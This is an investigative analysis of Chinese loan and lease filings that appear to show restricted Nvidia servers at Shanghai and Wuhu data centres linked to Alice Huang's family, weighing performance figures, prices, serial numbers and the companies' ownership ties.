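Wuhu is about 300 kilometres inland from Shanghai. Wuhu Century Longteng's project there has a planned investment of about 32.6 billion yuan, and two of its buildings were in use by November 2026, according to the financial commentator Li Dan, writing on the Chinese news site ifeng. The loan documents do not show whether the 252 modules are in those buildings, and a lender can take a claim over equipment anywhere in the country.

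The modules are the least documented part of the $270 million. No stock exchange disclosure comparable to Lettall's gives their delivery date, and because the company pledged them as collateral for a loan, it could have owned them for some time before April 2026. The date it acquired them matters for the link to Alice Huang, because China Money Network says her sister, Huang Yu, controlled Wuhu Century Longteng through investment vehicles until early 2026. If so, the company pledged the modules after Huang Yu gave up control, but it may have acquired them before.

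### The Shanghai data centre

Four of Century Litong's five leases list the equipment at the Yangtze River Delta AI supercomputing centre in Songjiang, a district of Shanghai. Lettall had also told investors in 2023 that the centre was a site for Century Litong's server-rental business, according to Reuters.

Reuters calls the centre a $6.3 billion complex developed by Century Huatong, a Chinese gaming company in which the technology group Tencent owns about 10 per cent. The $6.3 billion looks like the planned cost rather than money already spent. Li Dan gives the original plan as 45 billion yuan, or $6.3 billion at 7.1 yuan to the dollar, for 36,000 racks, the cabinets that hold servers. Just over 10,000 racks had been delivered by November 2026. The 512 servers in Century Litong's leases would fill a small fraction of those racks, so most of the equipment at the site is unrelated to these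 filings.

Li Dan reports that Century Huatong took control of the project company in the second half of 2020 and sold 50.1 per cent of it to GLP, an investor in warehouses and data centres, for 4 billion yuan in March 2021. If that account is correct, Century Huatong was no longer the majority owner of the building that housed Century Litong's servers by the time Century Litong leased them. The address alone is not enough to establish that Century Huatong owned or ran the servers, because data centres often provide space, power and cooling for other companies' machines.

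In 2020, Tencent and the Songjiang district government announced a strategic partnership to develop the centre. A Tencent spokesperson told Reuters that the company had never owned or operated the project, and that others had previously used its name and trademarks without authorisation. The spokesperson said Tencent's investment in Century Huatong was for the gaming business. Tencent also denied ever having a commercial relationship with Megaspeed or any of its subsidiaries.

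The 2020 announcement does not contradict Tencent's reply, because a partnership agreement does not make a company an owner or operator. Tencent's complaint about the use of its name is harder to reconcile with a public agreement to develop the site, though the company may have meant that developers kept using the name in ways it had not approved.

In the reply Reuters reported, Tencent's spokesperson said only that the company uses data-centre hosting providers, not whether it has rented space or computing power at the centre. Li Dan writes that the site serves Tencent among other companies. Even if it does, that is little evidence that Tencent used these servers, and Reuters states that the records do not establish that Tencent bought, rented or operated them.

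Lettall's disclosures do not establish who used the servers. Three customers provided about 299 million yuan of Century Litong's 384 million yuan in revenue in 2024, or nearly 78 per cent, but Lettall identifies them only as Companies One, Two and Three. It says its main customer contracts treat their contents as commercially sensitive and set a penalty of 20 per cent of the order's value for disclosing them. Such clauses are common in this business, but here they leave the users of most of the computing power unidentified.

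### Who has responded

Nvidia, Century Litong, Century Huatong, Lettall and AVIC did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Reuters could not reach Alice Huang, Huang Yu or Kang Wei, an investment executive married to Alice Huang.

A week earlier, on 18 November 2026, Lettall had told investors on an online question-and-answer platform that it obtained all its computing resources through lawful and compliant commercial channels and that its supply was stable, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. The statement came before the Reuters report, so it does not address the report's findings. It also does not name any chips or suppliers, and "lawful" could mean only that Lettall's purchases complied with Chinese law.

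## What computing power, price and network cards say about the chips

One filing, apparently for a Century Litong lease, is detailed enough to compare with Nvidia's published specifications. Reuters reports that it covers 128 servers with eight GPUs each, or 1,024 chips, and lists their combined computing power as "989 PFLOPs". A petaflops (PFLOPS) is a thousand trillion calculations a second, or 1,000 teraflops (TFLOPS), the unit chipmakers use to rate a single chip. Reuters doesn't name the chip model, but the computing power figure greatly narrows the possibilities.

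### Which chips fit 989 petaflops

Divided equally among 1,024 chips, the filing's 989 PFLOPS is 966 TFLOPS per chip, close to the H100's rating of 989 TFLOPS. At that rating, 1,024 chips would total 1,013 PFLOPS, 2.4 per cent more than the filing lists. The filer may have converted teraflops to petaflops by dividing by 1,024 instead of 1,000, as people often do with computer memory, which would give exactly 989. Or the filer may have copied the rating of one chip and written the wrong unit. Both explanations are guesses, but both imply a chip rated at 989 TFLOPS, and a three-digit match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

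A chip has several speed ratings, depending on precision and sparsity. Precision is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number, and shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. Sparsity lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a suitably prepared model, which doubles its rated speed.

On its product page, Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers with sparsity. According to a footnote in Nvidia's data sheet, such figures are halved without sparsity, which gives 989. The product page also lists 989 as the chip's rating with sparsity for TF32, a more precise format. For a board with eight H100s, Nvidia (2023) gives 7,915 TFLOPS in TF32, and 128 such boards again come to 1,013 PFLOPS. The filer could have used either rating, since both are for the H100.

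The figure also suggests that the chip, if it is an H100, is the SXM version, which is used in eight-GPU boards. Nvidia also sells the H100 on two slower plug-in cards, which reach about 757 and 836 TFLOPS at 16 bits without sparsity. With 1,024 chips, those cards would total 775 or 856 PFLOPS, neither of which matches the figure.

The older A100 is too slow to fit. Nvidia (2022) rates it at 312 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, or 624 with sparsity, so 1,024 chips would provide 319 or 639 PFLOPS. The A800 has the same arithmetic speed. To reach 989 PFLOPS without sparsity, each server would need about 25 of either chip instead of eight.

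### The US control measure and the H20

The H20 matters more because it was the most powerful chip Nvidia had designed for China that could still be exported there without a licence when Century Litong's servers arrived in 2024. The export rules limited its speed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. This score is the chip's speed in TFLOPS, not counting sparsity, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, so the threshold at 16 bits is 300 TFLOPS. The H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is more than three times the threshold. The A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is just above it.

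Data-centre chips scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 also need a licence if their "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 1.6. If the H20 is the same size as the H100, 814 square millimetres, a score of 2,400 would give it a density of 2.9. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 without a licence only by keeping its score below 2,400, which corresponds to 150 TFLOPS at 16 bits. The H20's commonly quoted rating, 148 TFLOPS, gives a score of 2,368.

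| Chip | TFLOPS per chip at 16 bits, without sparsity | Calculated total for 1,024 chips | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 312 | 319 PFLOPS | 4,992 |
| H20 | About 148 | 152 PFLOPS | About 2,370 |
| H100, H800, H200 (SXM) | 989 | 1,013 PFLOPS, or 989 if divided by 1,024 | About 15,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 2,250 | About 2,300 PFLOPS | About 36,000 |

On these figures, 1,024 H20s would have less than a sixth of the computing power stated in the filing. Switching to 8-bit numbers and counting sparsity would quadruple their total, but only to about 606 PFLOPS. If the filing describes the machines correctly, they are not H20 servers.

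### Why the match does not settle legality

The H100, H200 and H800 have the same arithmetic speed. The H800 has slower links between chips than the H100, and the H200 has faster memory, but Reuters reports no figures for link speed or memory speed.

The H200 is less likely than the H100 or the H800, at least if this batch is one of the two that Century Litong appears to have received in May 2024. Reports from that spring still described the H200's arrival as imminent. The H800 is a realistic candidate because EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of H800 servers that later appeared in Chinese government filings.

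The servers could have reached China lawfully without a licence only if they contained H800s imported before the October 2023 rule. Someone would then have held them for at least seven months, or used them elsewhere, before Century Litong's supplier delivered them. That is possible, since Chinese companies had good reason to stockpile chips before the rules tightened, but an H20 purchase would have been easier to explain. If the chips were H100s, or H800s imported after the rule, the shipment needed a US licence, and nothing in the filing indicates that anyone had one.

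This analysis depends on a performance figure that nobody at the registry checked. A borrower could exaggerate it to make a server look like better collateral, or a clerk could copy the wrong specification. The price is a partial check, because a leasing company has more reason to care about what it pays than about a technical description.

### What the price suggests

Reuters values the servers at up to $450,000 each. That is about 3.2 million yuan at the 2024 exchange rate Reuters used for the leases as a whole, or 3.0 million at the November 2026 rate. The published prices for comparison are rough because they come from anonymous distributors and an underground market.

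In early 2024, distributors were offering eight-GPU H20 servers for 1.4 million yuan, according to an insider quoted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. The same person said H800 servers had sold for around 2 million yuan when they came out a year earlier. H100 servers cost much more because buyers in China had to get them through purchasing agents and shell companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China* says quotes had once exceeded 3 million yuan. Zuhair's *NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs See 10% Price Drop In Chinese Black Market* reports a fall of about a tenth by spring 2024, which implies a price of roughly 2.7 million yuan.

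| Eight-GPU server | Price in China | Date |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1.4 million yuan | Early 2024 |
| H800 | About 2 million yuan | Early 2023, at launch |
| H100 | Over 3 million yuan at its peak, then roughly 2.7 million | Before and around April 2024 |
| H200 | No comparable price; not yet on the market | Spring 2024 |
| Server in the filing | Up to 3.0 or 3.2 million yuan, depending on the exchange rate | 2024 |

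TrendForce's *Rumored Sharp Drop in H100 Server Black Market Prices in China* (2024) attributes the H100 prices to one newspaper, Taiwan's Economic Daily News. The other English-language accounts appear to repeat the same report, so the prices are less well supported than they look.

Still, the declared value is more than twice the price of an H20 server and close to that of an H100 server in the same months. Ordinary fees and taxes could hardly explain the difference from the H20 price, so the declared value supports the conclusion from the computing power.

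The declared value does not rule out the H800. The 2 million yuan price dates from the H800's launch, before the United States restricted the chip, and scarcity probably raised it afterwards. TweakTown's *China's black market price of NVIDIA's H100 AI GPU has plummeted* says the 3 million yuan peak was 50 per cent above the official price, which puts the official price of an H100 server at about 2 million yuan, the same as an H800 server at launch. The two machines do the same calculations at the same speed, so a buyer who couldn't easily get either might have paid a similar premium for both. A dealer who had imported H800s lawfully in 2023 could also have charged the 2024 market price. The declared value is therefore better evidence of when the servers were sold than of when they entered China.

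Tax and interest make the comparison less exact. China's value-added tax adds 13 per cent, and the press reports do not say whether their prices include it. If they don't, a 2.7 million yuan H100 server comes to 3.05 million with tax. Adding the roughly 6 per cent interest estimated for Century Litong's leases brings it to 3.2 million, which is the declared value at the 2024 exchange rate. With the same additions, an H20 server comes to only 1.7 million yuan.

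The declared value may include interest. Lettall disclosed that the Suyin lease, one of two that could match this filing, is worth 408.9 million yuan with tax. If the lease covers 128 servers, that is about $449,900 each at the 2024 exchange rate, almost exactly the maximum Reuters gives. The $450,000 would then be the total rent per server, and the purchase price would be lower. The total may also include installation and extra parts. Lettall says it reconfigures manufacturers' machines for customers, including their optical modules, switch chips and GPU memory.

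Century Litong's other servers are harder to identify. If all the dollar values use the 2024 exchange rate, the 256 machines outside the two 128-server deals cost about $334,000 each, or roughly 2.4 million yuan. That is between the H800's launch price and the H100's price that spring. They could be H100 servers bought after prices fell further, H800 servers, or a mixture. The price is too high to suggest H20s, but there is no computing power figure to check this against.

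The 252 modules in the Wuhu loan were valued, or at least financed, at about $278,000 each in April 2026. By the end of that month, a server with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The price had nearly doubled within months, partly because a crackdown on smuggling had cut supply. If each module were a complete B300 server, the collateral would be worth about $252 million and the bank would have lent only 28 per cent of its value. Such a loan would be very cautious, so the modules are probably something cheaper. They could still be parts of a Blackwell system, since Reuters does not say what a module contains.

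### What the network cards add

The filings also list more than 10,000 ConnectX-7 cards and 730 BlueField-3 units at the Shanghai data centre. A ConnectX-7 card carries up to 400 gigabits of data a second in each direction. The processors on a BlueField-3 handle networking, storage and security tasks that would otherwise take up the server's main processors.

Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server, the DGX H100, has eight ConnectX-7 cards to connect the GPUs to other servers and two more for storage and management. 10,000 cards would therefore equip 1,000 servers at ten per server, or 1,250 at eight. Server makers that use BlueField-3 typically fit one or two per machine, so 730 units would be enough for 365 to 730 servers. Century Litong's 512 leased servers fall within that range, but they would need only about 4,100 to 5,100 ConnectX-7 cards, far fewer than the inventory lists.

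The most likely reason for the extra cards is that the inventory covers more than the leased servers. Lettall put the cost of all its rental equipment at 2.557 billion yuan by the end of 2024, enough to buy about 920 servers at the leased servers' average price of 2.77 million yuan. It was renting out about 10,000 PFLOPS from equipment it owned or leased, which would take about 1,290 servers at the filing's rate of 7.7 PFLOPS per server.

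Both estimates are rough. Some of the money must have gone on other equipment, and Lettall does not say what precision or sparsity it assumes when it counts petaflops. Still, they fall on either side of the 1,000 to 1,250 servers that the ConnectX-7 cards could equip, so the inventory may reflect everything Century Litong had, not just what it leased. But Reuters does not say the inventory is Century Litong's, and other companies could own some of it. The site has also housed newer Nvidia equipment, including a rack of GB300 chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

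Some cards may not be in GPU servers. Storage and management machines also need network connections, and operators keep spares. Dealers also trade the cards separately. In June 2024, Century Litong sold processors, switches and network cards worth about 2.6 million yuan to the company that supplied its servers. The lower BlueField-3 count is easier to explain, since a GPU server can work without a BlueField-3.

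The network cards are weak evidence of which chips the servers contained. Nvidia's performance comparisons pair H100s with 400-gigabit networking and A100s with the previous generation, so ConnectX-7 cards suggest Hopper chips or later. But an H20 server can use the same card. A large order of fast network cards mainly shows that someone was building big clusters.

### Whether the network parts needed a licence

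The chip thresholds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule are based on processing performance, so they do not cover ordinary network cards. Another category covers chips that transfer at least 150 gigabytes a second over all their connections. ConnectX-7 probably qualifies, since its network and server connections can together carry about 228 gigabytes a second in both directions. But the United States controls that category only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not by themselves require a licence for China. Cards that encrypt data may also fall under encryption controls, which have exceptions for many commercial products. An ordinary commercial sale to China probably did not require a licence, but confirming this would require Nvidia's official classification of each card.

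US rules also restrict many computing parts when the seller knows they are for a supercomputer in China. They define a supercomputer partly as a system that can perform 200 PFLOPS on 32-bit numbers within about 1,180 cubic metres. An eight-GPU H100 board reaches 535 TFLOPS at that precision, so the 128 servers in the detailed filing would total about 68 PFLOPS. A cluster of about 374 such servers would reach the threshold if it fitted into that space. Century Litong leased enough servers to build one, but Reuters does not report whether the company connected them into a single system or how much space they occupied.

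## What serial numbers show about the chips and their route

A serial number belongs to a single machine, so it can identify a server's chips more directly than a performance figure or a price can. In late 2026 Bloomberg and the New York Times each matched serial numbers from Chinese financing documents to servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Their findings overlap only partly with the Reuters report. Wuhu Century Longteng appears in both the Times's findings and Reuters', but a different company, Century Litong, leased the 512 servers that make up most of Reuters' total.

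### From a serial number to a chip

The finance registry accepts general descriptions of equipment, so a filing need not include serial numbers. A careful creditor has good reason to add them, because servers of the same model look identical. If a borrower went bankrupt with 300 of them in one hall, each lender could use the numbers to identify its own. A creditor therefore has more reason to get serial numbers right than performance figures.

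The documents The Times read never name Nvidia. They describe the machines as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules", according to The Straits Times, which republished the investigation. The Times therefore traced the machines by serial number. It searched the registry for company names, copied the serial numbers from the filings and looked them up on the websites of two server makers, Super Micro of Silicon Valley and Gigabyte of Taiwan. The makers' records identify the product, which indicates which chips are inside.

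The manufacturer can trace a machine one step further than the public can, because its sales records should show the first customer and the shipping date. After that, the machine may change hands several times without the manufacturer knowing.

A serial number match identifies the chip only as precisely as the manufacturer's record does, because some server models can take more than one type of chip. Most of the servers on the Sharetronic invoices, for example, were a Super Micro model built for either the H100 or the H200. A record of each machine's parts would show which chip it had, but the model name alone would not, and it might not rule out the closely related H800 either.

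### How a match could mislead

Typing errors are the least serious problem because they can't explain hundreds of matches. A wrong digit would usually give a number that matches nothing or belongs to an unrelated product. It might occasionally give the number of another AI server made just before or after the real one, but that would barely change the conclusion.

A copied number is harder to rule out. Someone could take a genuine number from an invoice or a photograph of a server in another country and use it to borrow against a machine they don't have. The lookup would then return accurate details of a server that had never been to China. This would defraud the lender, so its likelihood depends on how well the lender checked. It seems unlikely for a large loan, because a bank would normally send somebody to inspect the servers.

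The manufacturer's record may also be out of date, since it describes the server as it left the factory. An owner can replace the board that carries the GPUs with one that has better or worse chips. Lettall, Century Litong's parent, has said that it reconfigures manufacturers' machines for its customers, so such changes are plausible in this business.

Even an accurate match does not confirm the address in the filing or show when the server reached China. In April 2024, Reuters found that Chinese entities had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through local resellers, in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro. It could not establish whether the resellers had acquired the equipment before the controls tightened, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The date matters mainly for chips such as the H800, which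 sellers could once ship to China without a licence.

### The New York Times investigation

The Times reviewed hundreds of pages of central-bank filings on servers that companies had pledged as collateral for loans. On 2 December 2026, it reported finding nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips at three companies with ties to Alice Huang and her family, in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. If each server has the usual eight GPUs, that is about 3,200 chips.

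Most of the servers contained H100 or H200 chips, and 28 had Blackwell chips. The H100 and H200 servers went to Wuhu Century Longteng, whose data centre project is in Anhui, and Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng, another data centre operator. If those two companies received all of them, the 28 Blackwell servers were probably at the company in Inner Mongolia, though that is only an inference from the Times's wording.

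Sellers can now get licences to export the H200 to China, but many of the filings predate the December 2025 decision to allow this, according to The Straits Times. An H200 that was already in China when a creditor registered it before that decision cannot have come in under one of those licences, so for the older filings it makes little legal difference whether a server held H100s or H200s.

The serial number matches are stronger evidence than the performance figure for Century Litong's 128 servers, which comes from a single line in one filing. The Times has hundreds of separate matches, and the manufacturers' records are independent of the Chinese borrowers. Unlike a performance figure, a serial number that matches an AI server on Super Micro's website would be hard for a borrower to invent. The main weakness is that outsiders cannot repeat the check without the serial numbers.

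A Gigabyte spokesperson also asked the Times for the records and said the company was investigating. In a written statement, Super Micro denied having any dealings with the three companies and said it was working with the authorities and others in the industry against "the shared challenge of illicit diversion". Nvidia did not reply to the Times.

Super Micro denied having these firms as customers. This is consistent with the findings, because the company could have built the servers and sold them to someone who resold them. Checking its sales records against the serial numbers would show who the first buyers were.

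In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. According to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), one has pleaded guilty, one has pleaded not guilty and the third has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, the article adds. Constantin does not connect the case to the servers in the Chinese filings, and a shared manufacturer is not enough to connect them.

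### Bloomberg's report on Dell servers

Bloomberg had been following equipment into Shanghai for several weeks before the Times published. Its 13 November article was about Dell servers with H800 chips bought by Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner. Chinese government filings later linked the servers to a Shanghai AI company. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg relied on those filings and on a person familiar with the purchase. Bloomberg did not say how the Shanghai company acquired the servers or whether Alice Huang took part.

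ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР* (2026), a Russian summary of the same article, goes further and describes the equipment as smuggled. Whether that is accurate depends on whether the servers went to Shanghai before or after the October 2023 rule. Aperia's purchase is also not evidence that Aperia sent the servers to China, since it may have sold them to someone else first.

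The H800 chips and the Shanghai location are weak evidence that the Dell machines are the same equipment as Century Litong's 128 servers. The H800 is one of the chips that would fit the performance figure for those servers, but Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers, and Shanghai has many data centres.

### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

Bloomberg's second article, published on 27 November, covers a much newer machine, a GB300 NVL72 rack. Shanghai Shuoyao, a company active at the Yangtze River Delta site, had pledged it to Shanghai Innovation Bank for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The rack holds 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Grace processors in a single cabinet that is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The Business Times reports that Jensen Huang once claimed such systems were too big to smuggle.

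Documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November 2026 included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked it up in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had built the rack, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought it, citing company policy, and said that all its business complied with the law.

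The rack's size makes a fictitious registration less likely, because a bank employee visiting the data centre could hardly miss it or mistake an ordinary server for it. Replacing its chips would also be much harder than in an ordinary server, because the GPUs and Grace processors share circuit boards.

But the loan looks large for one rack. In April 2026, a server with eight B300 chips, the same generation as those in the GB300, cost about 7 million yuan in China. At that price per chip, a rack's 72 chips would cost 63 million yuan, well below the 96 million the bank lent. Prices may have kept rising after April, and a rack includes expensive parts that a server doesn't, but Shuoyao may well have offered other security too.

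A second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server, another Blackwell machine, in documents for a 90 million yuan loan in late 2025. The lender was a finance-leasing firm that belongs to a Shanghai government agency. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, Stan reports. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the GB300 rack because it relies on Kezhan's own description, with no reported serial-number match.

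The loan amount is plausible. If all 33 machines secured the 90 million yuan, the loan comes to about 2.7 million yuan per machine, close to the average value of Century Litong's leased servers. A borrower who wanted to exaggerate would also have had little reason to choose chips whose presence in China raises legal questions. If the description is right, the GB200 needed a US licence, and so did the H200s, which were in China before the first licences under the new policy.

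Bloomberg did not establish how any of this equipment reached Shanghai. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that Bloomberg also said it had no evidence that Megaspeed shipped Nvidia equipment to the site. Shuoyao has confirmed that it is a Megaspeed service provider and calls the relationship "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", as quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese Data Center Tied to Alice Huang Found Using Nvidia's Powerful AI* (2026).

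### Gigabyte's shipment to Malaysia

At a press conference on 30 November, three days after Bloomberg's article, Gigabyte spokesperson Vincent Liu said the company had traced the serial numbers to equipment it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte could not explain why the rack was in Shanghai and said it was never supposed to go there, AsiaOne reports.

The French news agency AFP gave a slightly different account. Its report, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), says Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack in China was the one it had sent to Malaysia. Both accounts can be right, because Gigabyte can tell from its records which rack the number belongs to, but only an inspection would confirm that this rack is the one in Shanghai. The simplest test would be to ask the Malaysian customer to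 show where its rack is now.

Gigabyte described the rack as a sample machine and said it had obtained US export permission before shipping it, according to DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026). The headline quotes the company as saying it was also a victim. Voltgrid News notes that Gigabyte has not published the licence.

A licence would be slightly surprising, because sales to Malaysia generally did not need one in late 2025. Perhaps the customer had a Chinese parent company, or Gigabyte applied as a precaution. "US export permission" may also be a loose description of some other clearance. If there was a licence, the Commerce Department should already know who the customer was and how the customer said it would use the rack. Permission to ship to Malaysia would not have covered a later move to Shanghai.

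The rest of Gigabyte's reply was about its customers and its controls. AsiaOne and Voltgrid News report these points:

- It did not name the Malaysian customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. It said the Malaysian buyer accounted for a small share of its revenue.
- It believed it had made further shipments to the same customer, in small quantities, after the rack.
- It would stop supplying the customer immediately if it found a breach of their agreement.
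- It requires written assurances from customers that they will not divert servers, and it tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities.
- It plans to check where customers come from and who their shareholders are, and to help them apply for US licences under new limits on shipments to four South-East Asian countries.
- US officials and Taiwanese investigators had not contacted it, and it would co-operate with the authorities if new evidence emerged.

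Gigabyte refused to discuss Megaspeed, so it is unclear whether the Malaysian buyer was a Megaspeed subsidiary. Trade records show that Megaspeed's Indonesian arm imported Nvidia hardware from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit, but they don't identify the Malaysian buyer, which could be one of the country's many other data centre companies. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025, before Gigabyte shipped the rack, but her departure doesn't show what the company or its customers bought afterwards.

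The trace gives an earliest possible date for the rack's arrival in China. No such date is available for most of the equipment in the Chinese filings. The rack left Gigabyte in late 2025 and Shuoyao was using it as collateral by November 2026, so if it is in Shanghai, it must have arrived within about a year. The Malaysian customer could have sent it to China or resold it, perhaps in good faith.

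A customer's signed pledge doesn't show a manufacturer where a rack goes after delivery, as TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out, and serial numbers often reveal it only afterwards. On the day of Gigabyte's press conference, Nvidia said it would require overseas chip buyers to use software that tracks the location of its technology. That could help with future sales, but it would not reconstruct the route of a rack that has already moved.

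### Which machines appear in which report

The three news organisations used similar filings, but they mostly found different companies. The table lists the equipment by company.

| Company | Equipment | Reported by | Evidence about the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century Litong | Up to 512 servers | Reuters | Performance figure and price for some; no reported serial-number match |
| Wuhu Century Longteng | 252 modules | Reuters | Loan amount only; no reported serial-number match |
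| Wuhu Century Longteng and Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng | H100 and H200 servers, roughly 370 in total if they received all of them | New York Times | Serial numbers checked on manufacturers' websites |
| Probably the company in Inner Mongolia | 28 Blackwell servers | New York Times | Serial numbers checked on manufacturers' websites |
| Shanghai Shuoyao | One GB300 rack with 72 GPUs | Bloomberg | Serial number in a warranty database; Gigabyte's sales records |
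| Shanghai Kezhan | One GB200 server and 32 H200 servers | Bloomberg | The company's description |
| A Shanghai AI company | Dell servers with H800 chips | Bloomberg | Filings and a person familiar with the purchase |

Reuters reports no serial numbers for Century Litong's 512 servers. The Times cannot have identified all of them, since it identified fewer than 400 servers across three companies. It names two companies as receiving H100 and H200 servers, and Century Litong is not one of them, so its results do not show which chips Century Litong had. The creditors may have left serial numbers out of those filings, in which case searching the registry would not identify the servers. Lettall or the leasing companies could still settle which chips the servers had by publishing the serial numbers from their delivery records.

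The GB300 rack is not among the 512, because Century Litong's leases date from 2024 and Gigabyte did not ship the rack until late 2025. TechSpot suggests that the rack's trace was particularly significant because much of the equipment in the Reuters report was at the same Shanghai site. The shared address shows that restricted Nvidia equipment probably reached that data centre. But several companies keep machines there, so a rack that one of them obtained in 2025 or 2026 is weak evidence about servers that another leased in 2024.

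It is harder to tell whether the 252 modules are among the roughly 370 Hopper servers the Times counted. Wuhu Century Longteng pledged the modules to Ping An Bank in April 2026. The Times also looked at collateral for loans, found H100 and H200 servers at the same company, and says that some filings call the machines "modules". A registry search by name should return all of a company's current filings, so Reuters and the Times, presumably searching within weeks of each other, would have seen much the same documents for Wuhu Century Longteng. The numbers are also compatible, since including the 252 in the Times's count would leave about 120 servers for Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng.

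So the Times may well have identified some or all of the 252 modules. But neither news organisation says so, and Wuhu Century Longteng could have pledged other servers in filings that Reuters did not count. Many of the Times's filings date from before December 2025, while the Ping An loan came four months later. Comparing the serial numbers in the Ping An filing with the Times's list would settle this quickly, but until that is done, the chips in the modules remain unidentified.

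Adding the Times's nearly 400 servers to Reuters' 764 gives more than 1,100, but because the reports overlap, up to 252 servers could be counted twice. The combined total could be closer to 900, or lower if Reuters' figure includes duplicate filings.

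## How the companies are connected to Alice Huang and her family

Alice Huang is reportedly connected to the servers mainly through her sister Huang Yu and an investment executive, Kang Wei. Reuters describes Kang as Alice Huang's husband, while the New York Times investigation in The Straits Times says only that he "appears to be" her husband.

Lettall, the listed maker of television parts, already owned at least 90 per cent of Century Litong when Century Litong signed the first of its 2024 leases. Huang Yu reportedly gave up control of the other borrower, Wuhu Century Longteng, at most a few months before its 2026 loan. Century Litong's leases make up about three-quarters of Reuters' $270 million total, so most of that sum is linked to Alice Huang and her family through the older and weaker of the two connections.

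The table lists the reported links. The source for Century Huatong's early stake is *China's Lettall Hits 2 1/2-Year High on Plan to Take Majority Stake* (Tang, 2023), a news report published the day after Century Litong was founded.

| Link | Type | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Century Longteng founded Century Litong and kept a minority stake | Shareholding | 1 June 2023 to 20 May 2024 | Lettall |
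| An investment company linked to Huang Yu and Kang Wei held shares in Shanghai Century Longteng | Shareholding | Not stated; over by November 2026 | AsiaOne, carrying Reuters |
| Kang Wei was executive director of Shanghai Century Longteng | Directorship | 2022 | AsiaOne, carrying Reuters |
| Century Huatong owns Shanghai Century Longteng | Shareholding | 63 per cent in June 2023; full control by November 2026 | Tang; Reuters |
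| Huang Yu controlled Wuhu Century Longteng through investment vehicles | Shareholding | Until early 2026 | China Money Network |
| Kang Wei chaired Wuhu Century Longteng | Directorship | Until 2024 | The Straits Times |
| Century Huatong holds an interest in 7Road, Megaspeed's former parent | Common investor | Current in November 2026 | China Money Network |
| Century Huatong owns 70 per cent of a company where Alice Huang was a director | Shareholding and past directorship | Not stated | AsiaOne, carrying Reuters |

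A company's shareholders can profit from it and its directors can help run it, but being related to one of them does not by itself let a person do either.

### How Century Litong passed to Lettall

Shanghai Century Longteng, a data-centre company, founded Century Litong on 1 June 2023 with registered capital of 50 million yuan. The same day, Lettall announced that it would take a 90 per cent stake in Century Litong for 450 million yuan. Tang describes this as a purchase from Century Longteng, which would mean Century Longteng received the money.

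That is probably wrong. Lettall calls the contract it signed on 20 June 2023 a capital increase agreement, and a Lettall notice of 23 April 2024 lists Century Litong's registered capital as 500 million yuan, all paid in. The 450 million yuan therefore almost certainly went into Century Litong itself. Century Longteng was left with 10 per cent of a much larger company for the 50 million yuan it had put in.

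Lettall bought the remaining 10 per cent in two steps. By 23 April 2024 it owned 95.10 per cent and Century Longteng 4.90 per cent, and on 20 May 2024 it acquired the rest. The two documents don't show the price of either transfer or whether Century Longteng made a profit.

Lettall was already running Century Litong before it owned all of it. In April 2024, Century Litong's legal representative, the person who signs on a Chinese company's behalf, was a Lettall shareholder. Shao Shuwei, Lettall's chairman and controlling shareholder, offered to lend Century Litong up to 300 million yuan for three years, and the legal representative had to abstain from a vote on the loan because of a connection to Shao. Lettall's computing business grew from 10 employees at the end of 2023 to 43 a year later, including teams that install and maintain servers.

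The family's possible financial interest at this stage was small. In June 2023, Century Huatong owned 63 per cent of Century Longteng. Other shareholders, including a Shanghai state-backed fund and the investment company linked to Huang Yu and Kang, held the remaining 37 per cent. If Century Huatong still held 63 per cent in April 2024, the investment company's indirect share of Century Litong was less than 2 per cent (37 per cent of 4.9 per cent). Century Litong made a profit of about 81 million yuan in 2024. Even if the investment company had kept that share all year, its part of the profit would have been less than 1.5 million yuan (about $210,000).

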